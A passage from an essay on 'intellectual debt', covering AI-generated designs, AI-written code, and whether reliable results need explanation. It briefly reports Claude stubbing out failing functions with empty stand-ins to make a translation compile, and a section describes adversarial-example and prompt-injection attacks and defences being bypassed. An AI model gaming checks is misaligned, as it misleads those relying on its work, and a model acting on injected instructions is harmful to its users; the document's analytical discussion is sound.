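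Methods without neural networks can also produce unexplained designs. Thompson's program had none, and neither does the newer method in USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), in which a researcher named Chenna uses guided random search without training data. His chips use several layers of metal, while the Princeton research used one, and the university says his are smaller and perform better. The extra layers probably also make a shape harder to explain.

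Neither group appears to have published how long a person takes to explain one of these shapes. Engineers may rarely try, because a company that needs a slightly different part can generate another in minutes.

### More than fifty detectors, three of them explained in detail

One set of machine-made designs comes with a record of how many of them people have explained. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better ways to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. The American observatory LIGO sends laser light along two arms four kilometres long and compares their lengths. A passing wave changes one length relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

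Layouts of mirrors and lasers are hard to search because there is no halfway point between having a mirror and not having one. The researchers therefore started from a grid with far more components than a detector needs. A fully transparent mirror has no effect, so a program can remove a mirror by gradually raising its transparency. Their program, Urania, adjusted hundreds of such settings at once in a simulation. It ran for about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor.

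Krenn and colleagues report 50 successful designs, although their breakdown by purpose adds up to 59. In simulation, each beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO design, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for the same purpose. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it could record about 69 times as many collisions.

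The first designs were incomprehensible. Rana Adhikari said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that they had no sense of symmetry or beauty, and that he would have called one of them ridiculous if a student had proposed it. After cleaning up the output, the team still needed months to understand the design, which included an extra three-kilometre ring where light circulated before reaching the detector. The team concluded that the ring probably applied ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

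The paper explains three designs in detail, or about one in twenty. Most of the designs the team examined share one feature. In LIGO, a single laser beam enters at the corner where the arms meet and splits in two, whereas in these designs a separate beam enters each arm from the side. If the two beams are exactly out of step, the laser light cancels at the exit while the signal from a gravitational wave adds up. This arrangement is part of the explanation for many of the designs.

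The simulation also let the team test its explanations by switching off a single effect, which pharmacologists cannot do as cleanly in a patient. In the design for detecting exploding stars, the team thought that light pushing on low-mass mirrors was amplifying the signal. To check, it gave the simulated mirrors infinite mass so that light could not move them. The signal was about a thousand times stronger when light could move the mirrors.

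The explanation for why the all-purpose design works is not settled. The paper mainly credits a long filter that cancels quantum noise, while the team's web page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, credits a way of recycling the signal that widens the range of frequencies the detector can pick up. Both could be partly right, but they would lead an engineer to look for a fault in different places.

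People found some of the designs' weaknesses only by looking closely. When the team scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced detectors that had sharp peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies and were of little use at others. The simplified versions of some designs also had unacceptable noise from heat in the mirror coatings, so the team had to optimise them again with longer distances between mirrors.

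The paper appeared in a journal in April 2025. Hanks, who edits the science news site The Debrief, reported that many of the tricks in the published collection were still baffling. If one team needed three months to explain each design, which is a guess, the 47 or more that remain would take it about twelve years. No observatory has built one of these detectors, so they are not yet intellectual debt in Zittrain's sense. An observatory would probably want a good explanation of a detector before spending years building it.

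### What made some explanations quicker

The best evidence comes from quantum optics, where Krenn and his colleagues have used several search programs to design experiments. According to Scientific American, they needed days or even weeks to understand the designs of an early program, MELVIN. They could understand the output of a later one, THESEUS, almost immediately. The field and many of the people were the same, so the main difference was probably the form of the output. The group's next program, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a graph, a diagram of points joined by lines, and adjusts the lines until the calculated result matches the one the physicists want.

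A clear diagram can still surprise experts. PyTheus found a new way to entangle two particles of light that had never met, so that they share a single quantum state. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was convinced the design must be wrong, because it looked nothing like the method physicists had used since 1993. The program had combined known effects from another part of optics. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed the design, and in December 2024 a team in China reported that it had built the experiment and it worked.

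Simplifying a design can also make it easier to understand, but it can reduce performance. Krenn and colleagues accepted a simpler version of their neutron-star design with half the sensitivity of the original. A company that sells chips on performance may not accept that loss. Thompson's circuit was already small, which suggests that size is not the only obstacle to understanding a design. He had no simulation that included the power supply and every stray electrical effect, so he could study only the physical chip.

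In the longest waits, by contrast, the science needed for an explanation did not yet exist. Nobody could have explained how aspirin works in 1900, because nobody had discovered prostaglandins. For much of the 72 years the explanation took, more research on aspirin itself would probably have achieved little. The team studying the detectors needed only months because the necessary physics had been published decades earlier. Designs that rely on effects nobody has yet studied could take far longer to explain, even if a program draws them clearly. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that physicists will need new analysis tools to understand unconventional designs of this kind.

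## Software and AI development: output against human reading

Code goes into use much sooner than a new design for a gravitational-wave detector. Once a team merges a pull request (a programmer's proposed change) into the main program, customers may be running it the same day. Software is therefore a good test of the premises that AI produces results faster than people explain them and that unexplained results stay in use.

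### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

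The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The table gives approximate counts, calculated by applying the study's percentages to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
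| Not reviewed by any person other than the author | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so human reading increased, but much less than output did. The number of changes that no second person had looked at grew ninefold.

Reviewers did not get faster either. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first draft to merging. This figure rose to about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times recovered because the company let more changes skip review with written human comments.

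The usual signs of declining quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out defects that take longer to appear or code that is harder to maintain.

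Review is also only a rough guide to understanding. Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it closely, and the developer who directed the AI may be able to explain it even if nobody else looked. The company was also a favourable case for AI because it didn't limit spending on AI tools. It is uncertain how much of the extra output AI caused, though the extra code needs explaining whatever the cause. The main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output 1.46-fold, and some stricter methods give lower figures.

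### More code than releases

Much of the code that AI helps to write may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The cumulative increase in commits, the individual changes that programmers save, was 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

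Developers who used AI started 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) reports a 741 per cent increase in code written and a 20 per cent increase in releases. The two sources' figures probably differ because they use different measures. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise.

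Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do before code becomes a product. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, this elasticity gives an exponent of −3. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, then:

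output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When human and AI effort are both 1, output is 1. Doubling AI effort alone raises output to 1.21, but output cannot exceed 1.26 unless human effort also increases.

These results weaken the first premise somewhat, because code in an app that nobody downloads adds nothing to intellectual debt. However, releases may be getting bigger. If the same share of commits still reaches users, 2.8 times as many commits in 1.3 times as many releases means more than twice as many changes per release. Counting releases would then underestimate how much new code people were using.

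### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He switched because Zig programmers must free memory by hand, which had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks, while Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

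Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Then, for each of the 1,448 files, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made corrections. About 64 copies worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

None of the code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked Claude to make every part compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner generally responded to such problems by changing the instructions instead of repairing the code himself. He merged the new version once it passed all of Bun's tests, which include more than a million checks.

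The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line a second without a break would need nearly 12 days to read them, longer than the translation took. Sumner compared much of the code with the original, but not all of it. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions.

He says that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust code. If so, the translation added little intellectual debt, because people could already explain the original code and Sumner deliberately kept its design. In Naur's terms, the team still had its theory of the program. Claude's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem likewise added little debt, because people could already explain the original proof.

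The tests took the place of a full comparison by a person. They could run on both versions because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. But they could only catch differences in cases that somebody had thought to test. By July, users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed.

One of these faults shows why reading the two versions side by side was not enough either. In Zig, a line that checks the result of an operation always runs the operation. The matching line in Rust looks almost the same, but the compiler removes it from the version released to users. Here, the operation added a file to the list Bun uses to update a web page while a developer is editing it. Bun skipped this step in the released version but still performed it in the version its own developers used for debugging. In another case, Claude left a temporary number in the code, which cut how many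 long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

Sumner's claim is therefore more convincing for Bun's overall design than for its line-by-line behaviour. It may also become less true over time, because his team plans to gradually rewrite the translation in more typical Rust, which will make it look less like the Zig code they know.

People were relying on the translation well before its general release. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, switched to it on 17 June, about five weeks after Sumner merged it. Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code and found a version number for Bun that was not yet public.

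### Starting with an explanation, or without one

Sumner had five years' knowledge of Bun before Claude translated it, but the student team that Margaret-Anne Storey described had no such knowledge to start from. The students were building a new product for an entrepreneurship course and hurrying to meet milestones, and after seven or eight weeks they could no longer change their own program. Storey does not say whether AI wrote any of their code, so the story is evidence about the effects of working quickly more than about the effects of AI.

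Michael Würsch and others replied to Storey that this kind of loss is just poor engineering, which clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation should prevent. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI makes it so easy to add to a program that even a disciplined team may have to slow down deliberately for its understanding to keep up. She suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-written change before users get it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of the changes had no reviewer other than the author, so the author would have to be that person for those changes.

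Some experimental evidence suggests that people who start without an explanation are at greater risk. Ginac cites a study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library were then worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who learned it without AI. Experienced developers may also lose track of a program, like the payment engineer in Ginac's example, but nobody has measured this directly.

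He predicts that if engineers stopped understanding their code, they would notice failures as quickly as before, and might see no more of them, but would take longer to diagnose each one. A company could therefore have the steady revert rate that He and colleagues found even if its engineers no longer understood their code.

### AI systems built with AI

AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude does this work under human supervision. Both sets of figures are Anthropic's own, and the company acknowledges that it used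 its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

These figures measure output and don't show how much of it people understand. Claude could write 80 per cent of the code whether Anthropic's engineers could explain every line or hardly any. An increase in either figure is nonetheless a reason to ask how much people still understand.

A mistake in code that trains a model can be especially hard to notice, because the model may still learn, only less well, and nobody knows exactly how well it should have done.

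### Techniques that worked before anyone knew why

AI researchers were relying on unexplained techniques long before AI wrote much of their code. One is batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015. During training, it rescales the numbers going into a layer of a neural network so that, across each batch of examples, they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one test, an image classifier using it reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

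Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked because it kept each layer's inputs stable while the layers before it were changing. Three years later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues disputed this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise after the rescaling and changed its average and spread at every step, which made the inputs unstable again. The network still trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. They proposed that the technique makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps.

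That dispute has ended, and researchers have several partial explanations but no single agreed one. Some found that batch normalisation helps very deep networks at the start of training by letting signals pass mostly through shortcuts between layers. In 2021 a team at DeepMind used findings like this to build image classifiers without batch normalisation that matched the best existing ones. Many image networks still use batch normalisation, but most large language models use other ways of rescaling.

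Researchers explained the Lion optimiser, a rule for adjusting weights during training, much faster. A team at Google announced it in February 2023 after a search program had tried out large numbers of such rules and people had simplified the best result. Lion looks only at whether recent examples suggest that a weight should go up or down, and ignores by how much. It also pulls every weight slightly towards zero:

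change in weight = −step size × (±1 + c × weight)

The constant c sets the strength of the pull. In October 2023, Lizhang Chen and colleagues showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* that the rule in effect looks for the lowest error while keeping every weight between −1/c and 1/c. If c is 0.1, those limits are −10 and 10. The pull on a weight of 12 is then 1.2, which is stronger than the ±1, so the weight falls whatever the examples suggest. Between the limits, the examples can move a weight either way.

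This account took eight months. In 2025 researchers extended it to Muon, a newer rule that some developers use to train large language models, so one theory now covers both rules. The theory explains what the rules do, but engineers can't reliably use it to predict which will work best for a given model.

Both techniques can be written in a few lines, and thousands of researchers had a reason to want them explained. An ordinary change to a company's program attracts no such interest, so it is more likely to remain unexplained for as long as it is used.

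### How long AI-written code lasts

If developers soon replaced most AI-written code, that could keep the backlog down. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. By the end of 2025, someone had changed or deleted 34.5 per cent of the lines in human pull requests. The figure was 24.1 per cent for assistants that a developer supervises, such as Copilot and Codex, and 38.0 per cent for Devin, an agent that works more independently.

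These percentages give every pull request equal weight, because a few enormous ones could otherwise dominate the result. Suppose one pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Then 91 per cent of the added lines have changed, but they all come from 1 per cent of the pull requests.

The lines that nobody had changed were typically about seven months old, so a loss of 24 to 38 per cent works out at roughly 4 to 6 per cent a month. In the queue with 100 arrivals and 20 explanations a month, the backlog levelled off at 800 when a tenth of the waiting results retired each month. At 4 to 6 per cent, it would level off between about 1,300 and 2,000.

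The real limit would probably be higher. The study counts a line as modified even if someone corrects a single character, so many of these changes don't retire the line. Changes also become less frequent as code ages. Half of the changes in the study came within about 40 days, so a line that survives its first few months may last for years.

By the end of 2025, 81 per cent of the files that supervised assistants had edited had changed again, but only 24 per cent of the lines the assistants had added had changed. The two figures are not directly comparable because each file also contains code from other authors, but they suggest that people and agents often add to a file while leaving the AI-written lines in place.

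Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code lasts longer than human code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers analysed their data in 88 ways to see how much the result depended on the method. For supervised assistants, hardly any reasonable method showed AI code to be shorter-lived than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed AI code to be shorter-lived when the researchers treated each line as separate evidence, but only three did when they allowed for one commit changing many lines in the same project. Under every method, people made most of the changes to AI-written code.

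All of this code comes from agents available up to August 2025, and developers may treat the output of newer ones differently. The evidence so far supports the premise that AI-written code stays in use and that people build on it. If agents keep producing code much faster than people can explain it, old code goes out of use too slowly to keep the unexplained backlog small. People may still understand some of the code that stays, since much of it may be simple and those who change it have usually had to work out at least part of what it does. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the surviving code its maintainers can explain.

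## Whether a reliable result needs an explanation

The company that doubled its pull requests read a smaller share of them, yet the share it later undid did not rise. If unexplained results work as well as explained ones, the backlog could grow for years without harm, and people might have better things to do than reduce it. The bioethicist Alex John London defends a similar view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019).

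### Tested treatments and mistaken theories

Some critics think doctors should not act on a model's recommendation unless somebody can justify it. In older medical software, a justification needed a model of causes and effects in the body and principles for applying it to a decision. London objects that medicine often lacks such causal knowledge. Doctors relied on aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and theories about why treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. He argues that when causal knowledge is this uncertain, verifying that a treatment or model works can matter more than explaining how it works.

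A trial of heart drugs in the 1980s supports him. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, which gave doctors a plausible reason to prescribe them, and many did. Researchers then compared the drugs with a placebo in 1,455 patients and found that the drugs were killing people. By 1989, 7.7 per cent of those on the drugs had died, against 3.0 per cent of those on the placebo.

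Requiring an explanation can also reduce accuracy. Suppose an opaque model misses five cancers in every hundred, and one that doctors can understand misses eight. A hospital that chooses the second model will miss three more cancers in every hundred.

London's argument is strongest for treatments tested in trials like this one, because the trials measure whether patients do better. Developers of medical models often only compare predictions with the records of patients whom doctors have already treated, which can't show what will happen once doctors act on the predictions.

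### Suggestions that people test separately

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) argues that opacity does no harm when a model only suggests an idea and scientists justify it by other means. One of his cases is about knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in space. They describe knots with both geometric and algebraic measurements, and they suspected that the two were connected but did not know how.

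A team trained a neural network to predict an algebraic number called the signature from a knot's geometry. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, so some connection probably existed. The team then measured how much each input affected the network's error and found three that mattered most. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke their first guess, so they revised it and proved this for a large class of knots:

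|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

Here the volume is that of the space around the knot, the injectivity radius measures how narrow that space becomes, and c is the same for every knot in the class. The proof does not involve the network, so mathematicians who use the theorem don't depend on the network and take on no intellectual debt.

Duede's other case is a network that forecasts where an earthquake's aftershocks will occur. It scored 0.85, which is the chance that it rates a random place that had an aftershock above one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best existing theory scored 0.583. By comparing the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, the researchers found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede says the improved theory rests on physics and on its own predictions, so nobody needs to know how the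 network worked. In 2019 the seismologists Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score using a formula with two adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 13,451. That supports Duede's point that the finding did not depend on the network, though it also suggests the researchers could have managed without one.

Duede does not extend this defence to cases where a model's output is itself the finding, as with predicted protein shapes, or where people base high-stakes decisions on it. He thinks good results on test data usually fall short of the justification a scientific discipline demands. London would accept a well-tested diagnostic model that Duede would still question. Duede's standard seems too strict for medicine, since regulators approve drugs such as modafinil on statistical evidence. But regulators ask for evidence from trials, and many models have only been tested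 on old records.

### A wheel that improved without a theory

People may always have built on things they did not understand. Some anthropologists think bows, boats and houses became so good because each generation copied what worked and kept the occasional improvement, without needing to know why it worked. Others think people had to reason about causes to develop such technology.

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with 140 students in Lille, who tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements (12⁴). Two things determine its speed. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, while a weight placed high up, or on the side towards which the wheel rolls, can give it a better start.

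The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels and the next student's were fast. After their attempts, they looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

| In the 14 chains that passed on only arrangements and speeds | First student | Fifth student |
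|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres an hour | 145.7 metres an hour |
| Time to roll one metre at that speed | 29 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Average score on the test of understanding | 4.60 out of 10 | 4.47 out of 10 |

The fastest possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains achieved about 70 per cent of the available improvement while their test scores stayed flat. Random guessing would score 3.3 on the test.

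In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next. These chains improved at a similar rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles. Students who inherited a theory about weights near the hub did better on test questions about that principle but worse on the other, and the reverse was true for theories about where to place the heavier side. Students whose theory covered only one principle also tried a narrower range of wheels. An incomplete explanation can therefore keep people from noticing what it leaves out, which is close to London's worry about medical theories.

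Later work casts doubt on the flat test scores. One of the three possible answers, "no difference", was always wrong. A rival team in Lyon suspected that students had chosen it about a third of the time because they expected all three answers to be equally common. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the team repeated the experiment with longer tests that left this option out. In the repeat experiment, understanding rose along with speed.

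Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. Test scores again had no clear relation to wheel speed, but people who wrote better theories also tended to build faster wheels, and the theories improved over the first four generations. They concluded that the test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. The written theories are not conclusive evidence of understanding either, because participants could read the previous person's theory and may have copied parts of it.

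The students in Lille had some understanding of what they were doing. Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they had avoided arrangements that were bad in every respect, and that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. Researchers found something similar outside the laboratory when they interviewed skilled Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania and compared their beliefs with engineering research. One researcher said in GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* that a complete causal understanding was not necessary, but that the makers were more likely to have causal knowledge of certain key features.

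People have probably always built on things they only partly understood. The wheel was unusually easy to improve by copying whatever worked, because each attempt produced an exact score in about half a minute and a bad wheel did no damage. This approach is far less safe with a drug that causes cancer after twenty years, because millions of people may have taken it before anyone discovers the harm.

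### What testing leaves out

Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide, and people in many places have inherited a long series of steps for making it safe to eat. Those who follow the steps often can't say what each one is for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that copying steps in this way works as long as circumstances stay the same. If the usual materials run out, a cook who knows why a step matters can look for a substitute. Without that knowledge, the cook may leave out the step that removes the poison.

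Circumstances can also change because people have started to use the result. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that was keeping asthma patients alive. Testing the model on more records would have confirmed the rule, since those patients had received the same care.

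The researchers had a more accurate neural network but decided not to use it on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. The readable rule let doctors see the danger in advance, whereas a trial in real hospitals might have exposed the fault, but only after patients were harmed.

An explanation can also make a model easier to repair. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model on pneumonia records that gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results. Doctors could find the curve for asthma and correct it without changing the others. In a neural network, the same mistake about asthma could be spread over thousands of weights, and retraining to remove it might change other predictions. Caruana's model was about as accurate as the opaque ones his team tried, so hospitals don't always have to give up accuracy to get an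 explanation.

### Inputs chosen to deceive

Ordinary testing is weakest against someone who wants a system to fail. Suppose that one image in a billion fools a classifier. A test on 100,000 random images has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such an image. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate one. Training uses the error to adjust the weights, and the attacker uses the same mathematics to adjust the picture:

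new pixel value = old pixel value + small step × (+1 or −1, whichever raises the error)

The changes can be too small to see because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker changes every one by 0.01. If each change moves the classifier's score by only 0.0001, all in the same direction, the score moves by 15, which could easily be enough to change the label from "cat" to "guacamole".

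Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Besides the cat, Zittrain described a 3D-printed turtle that Google's classifier identified as a rifle from almost any angle. He also said that small changes to an image of a skin lesion could switch a classifier's result from benign to malignant, and suggested that insurance payments might tempt someone to make such changes.

Those examples date from 2017 to 2019. Defences have improved since then but are still far from complete. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported one of the best results on a standard set of small images. Their classifier was right on about 94 per cent of the original images, but only about 74 per cent after an attack.

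The problem now extends to language models, including ones that read web pages or email and then take actions for a user. An attacker can hide an instruction in a page and hope the model follows it, which is called prompt injection. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against this and related attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, because a language model does not firmly separate its instructions from the text it is working on. No complete defence appears to have followed in 2026.

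These cases weaken the claim that explanations protect people from deception. Researchers have known for years roughly why such attacks succeed, and they still can't stop them. The explanation is useful in a more limited way, because it lets a company predict that a model with access to both strangers' emails and customers' bank accounts will be dangerous, even if the model has passed every test so far.

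### True statements with no short proof

Some results may also have no short explanation. Mathematicians can prove that some theorems have only very long proofs.

For any limit on proof length that a computer can calculate from a statement's length, some provable statements have only longer proofs. Suppose instead that every provable statement had a proof no longer than the square of its own length. A computer could then find out whether a statement of 100 symbols was provable by checking every string of up to 10,000 symbols. This would take absurdly long, but it would end. As Klainerman recounts, however, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every statement whether it is provable. Without a limit, a search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it may never end. The same contradiction follows for any other limit that a computer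 can calculate.

Kurt Gödel's work suggests how to construct an example. Take a formal system that proves only true statements, and in it write a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system shorter than a trillion symbols". If the statement were false, it would have a short proof, and the system would have proved something false. So it is true and has no short proof. The system can still prove it by checking every shorter string and confirming that none is a proof of it.

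Yet the reason just given for believing the statement is short. It assumes that the system proves only true statements, which the system cannot prove about itself. A result that needs an enormous proof from one set of axioms may therefore have a short one from a stronger set.

That example is contrived, but some ordinary questions also have enormous proofs. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their proof that it is impossible up to 7,825 took up 200 terabytes, and nobody knows a simple reason why the limit falls there. Klainerman warns that a proof that works only because a machine can check a vast number of cases may establish a fact but give little insight into why it holds.

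### Fifty years without a short proof

The four-colour theorem might be a result of this kind. Alfred Kempe published a short proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Heawood used Kempe's idea to prove that five colours are always enough, and that proof fits on a page. Appel and Haken proved in 1976 that four are enough, using a computer. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list of configurations the computer had to check to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a proof assistant had checked the whole argument. There is still no proof that a person could reasonably check by hand.

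The lack of an explanation does no harm to anyone who only needs to know that four colours are enough. Robertson, Seymour and Thomas even used the theorem in 1993 to prove part of Hadwiger's conjecture, a more general claim about colouring networks. A short proof might help with the rest of the conjecture, whereas checking hundreds of configurations has not.

But nobody has shown that a short proof is impossible. The list that Robertson and his colleagues checked is already much shorter than Appel and Haken's, which had more than 1,000 entries.

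### Patterns that may fit no simple theory

David Weinberger, a philosopher who writes about technology, suggests the same may be true of the natural world. Newton could summarise gravity in one formula, but other regularities might be too complicated for any formula people could grasp, even though a machine with enough data could predict them.

A counting argument makes this plausible. There are 2ⁿ possible records of n ones and zeros, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one record in a thousand has such a description. Most of the remaining records are random, though, and a machine could not predict them either. Weinberger's suggestion depends on patterns in between, which are regular enough for a machine to learn from examples but too complicated to put into a short rule. Whatever distinguishes photographs of cats from other photographs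 may be one of these.

It is hard to show that any particular pattern belongs in this group, because no program can find the shortest description of every record and people may not have found the right idea yet. The aftershock network, with 13,451 adjustable numbers, might have looked like good evidence for Weinberger until Mignan and Broccardo did as well with a model that had two. A large model is evidence that people have not found a simple theory, but only weak evidence that none exists.

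### When nobody can repay

Calling a result a debt may seem wrong if it has no explanation that people could use, because the word suggests that enough research would repay it. It may be more like a bad loan, which a lender writes off as a loss. But with a theorem, there may be no real loss. If the only reason for a fact is a very long calculation that a machine has checked, people who use the fact lose only the hope of a shorter reason.

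A trained model is different, because its users still face the failures that an explanation would have helped them foresee. A patient faces the same risk whether the hospital failed to look for an explanation or none existed. The word "debt" still usefully describes this risk, even if it wrongly suggests that the risk will one day end.

People can usually repay part of an intellectual debt. There may be no short theory of how a model recognises pneumonia, but researchers can find out that the model depends on the type of scanner or on how hospitals treat asthma. This partial explanation can prevent a particular failure without anyone having to understand all the model's weights.

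London and Duede are right about many unexplained results, and Zittrain is right about others. Whether a result needs an explanation depends mostly on how people use it.

| Kind of result | Is verification or testing enough? | When that changes |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a machine-checked proof | Yes, for anyone who only needs to know that it is true | Somebody wants to extend the method |
| A suggestion that scientists then prove or test separately | Yes | People start acting on suggestions without testing them |
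| A tool that people improve by trial and error | Yes, while failures appear quickly and cost little | Failures become slow to appear or very costly |
| A drug or model that has done well in trials | Usually, for patients and conditions like those in the trials | Doctors use it on other patients, for longer or alongside new treatments |
| A prediction based only on past records | No, if people will act on it in ways that change the outcome | A trial measures what happens when they do |
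| A system that takes inputs from strangers | No, if a wrong answer could do serious harm | People limit what a wrong answer can do |
| A program that people have to keep changing | No | People stop changing it |

The same result can start to need an explanation when it is put to a new use. A hospital might buy a model to help researchers choose which patients to study, and a year later use it to decide who gets a bed. The model's weights and test scores would be the same, but the hospital would now need an explanation for its results.

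## Rules for limiting the backlog

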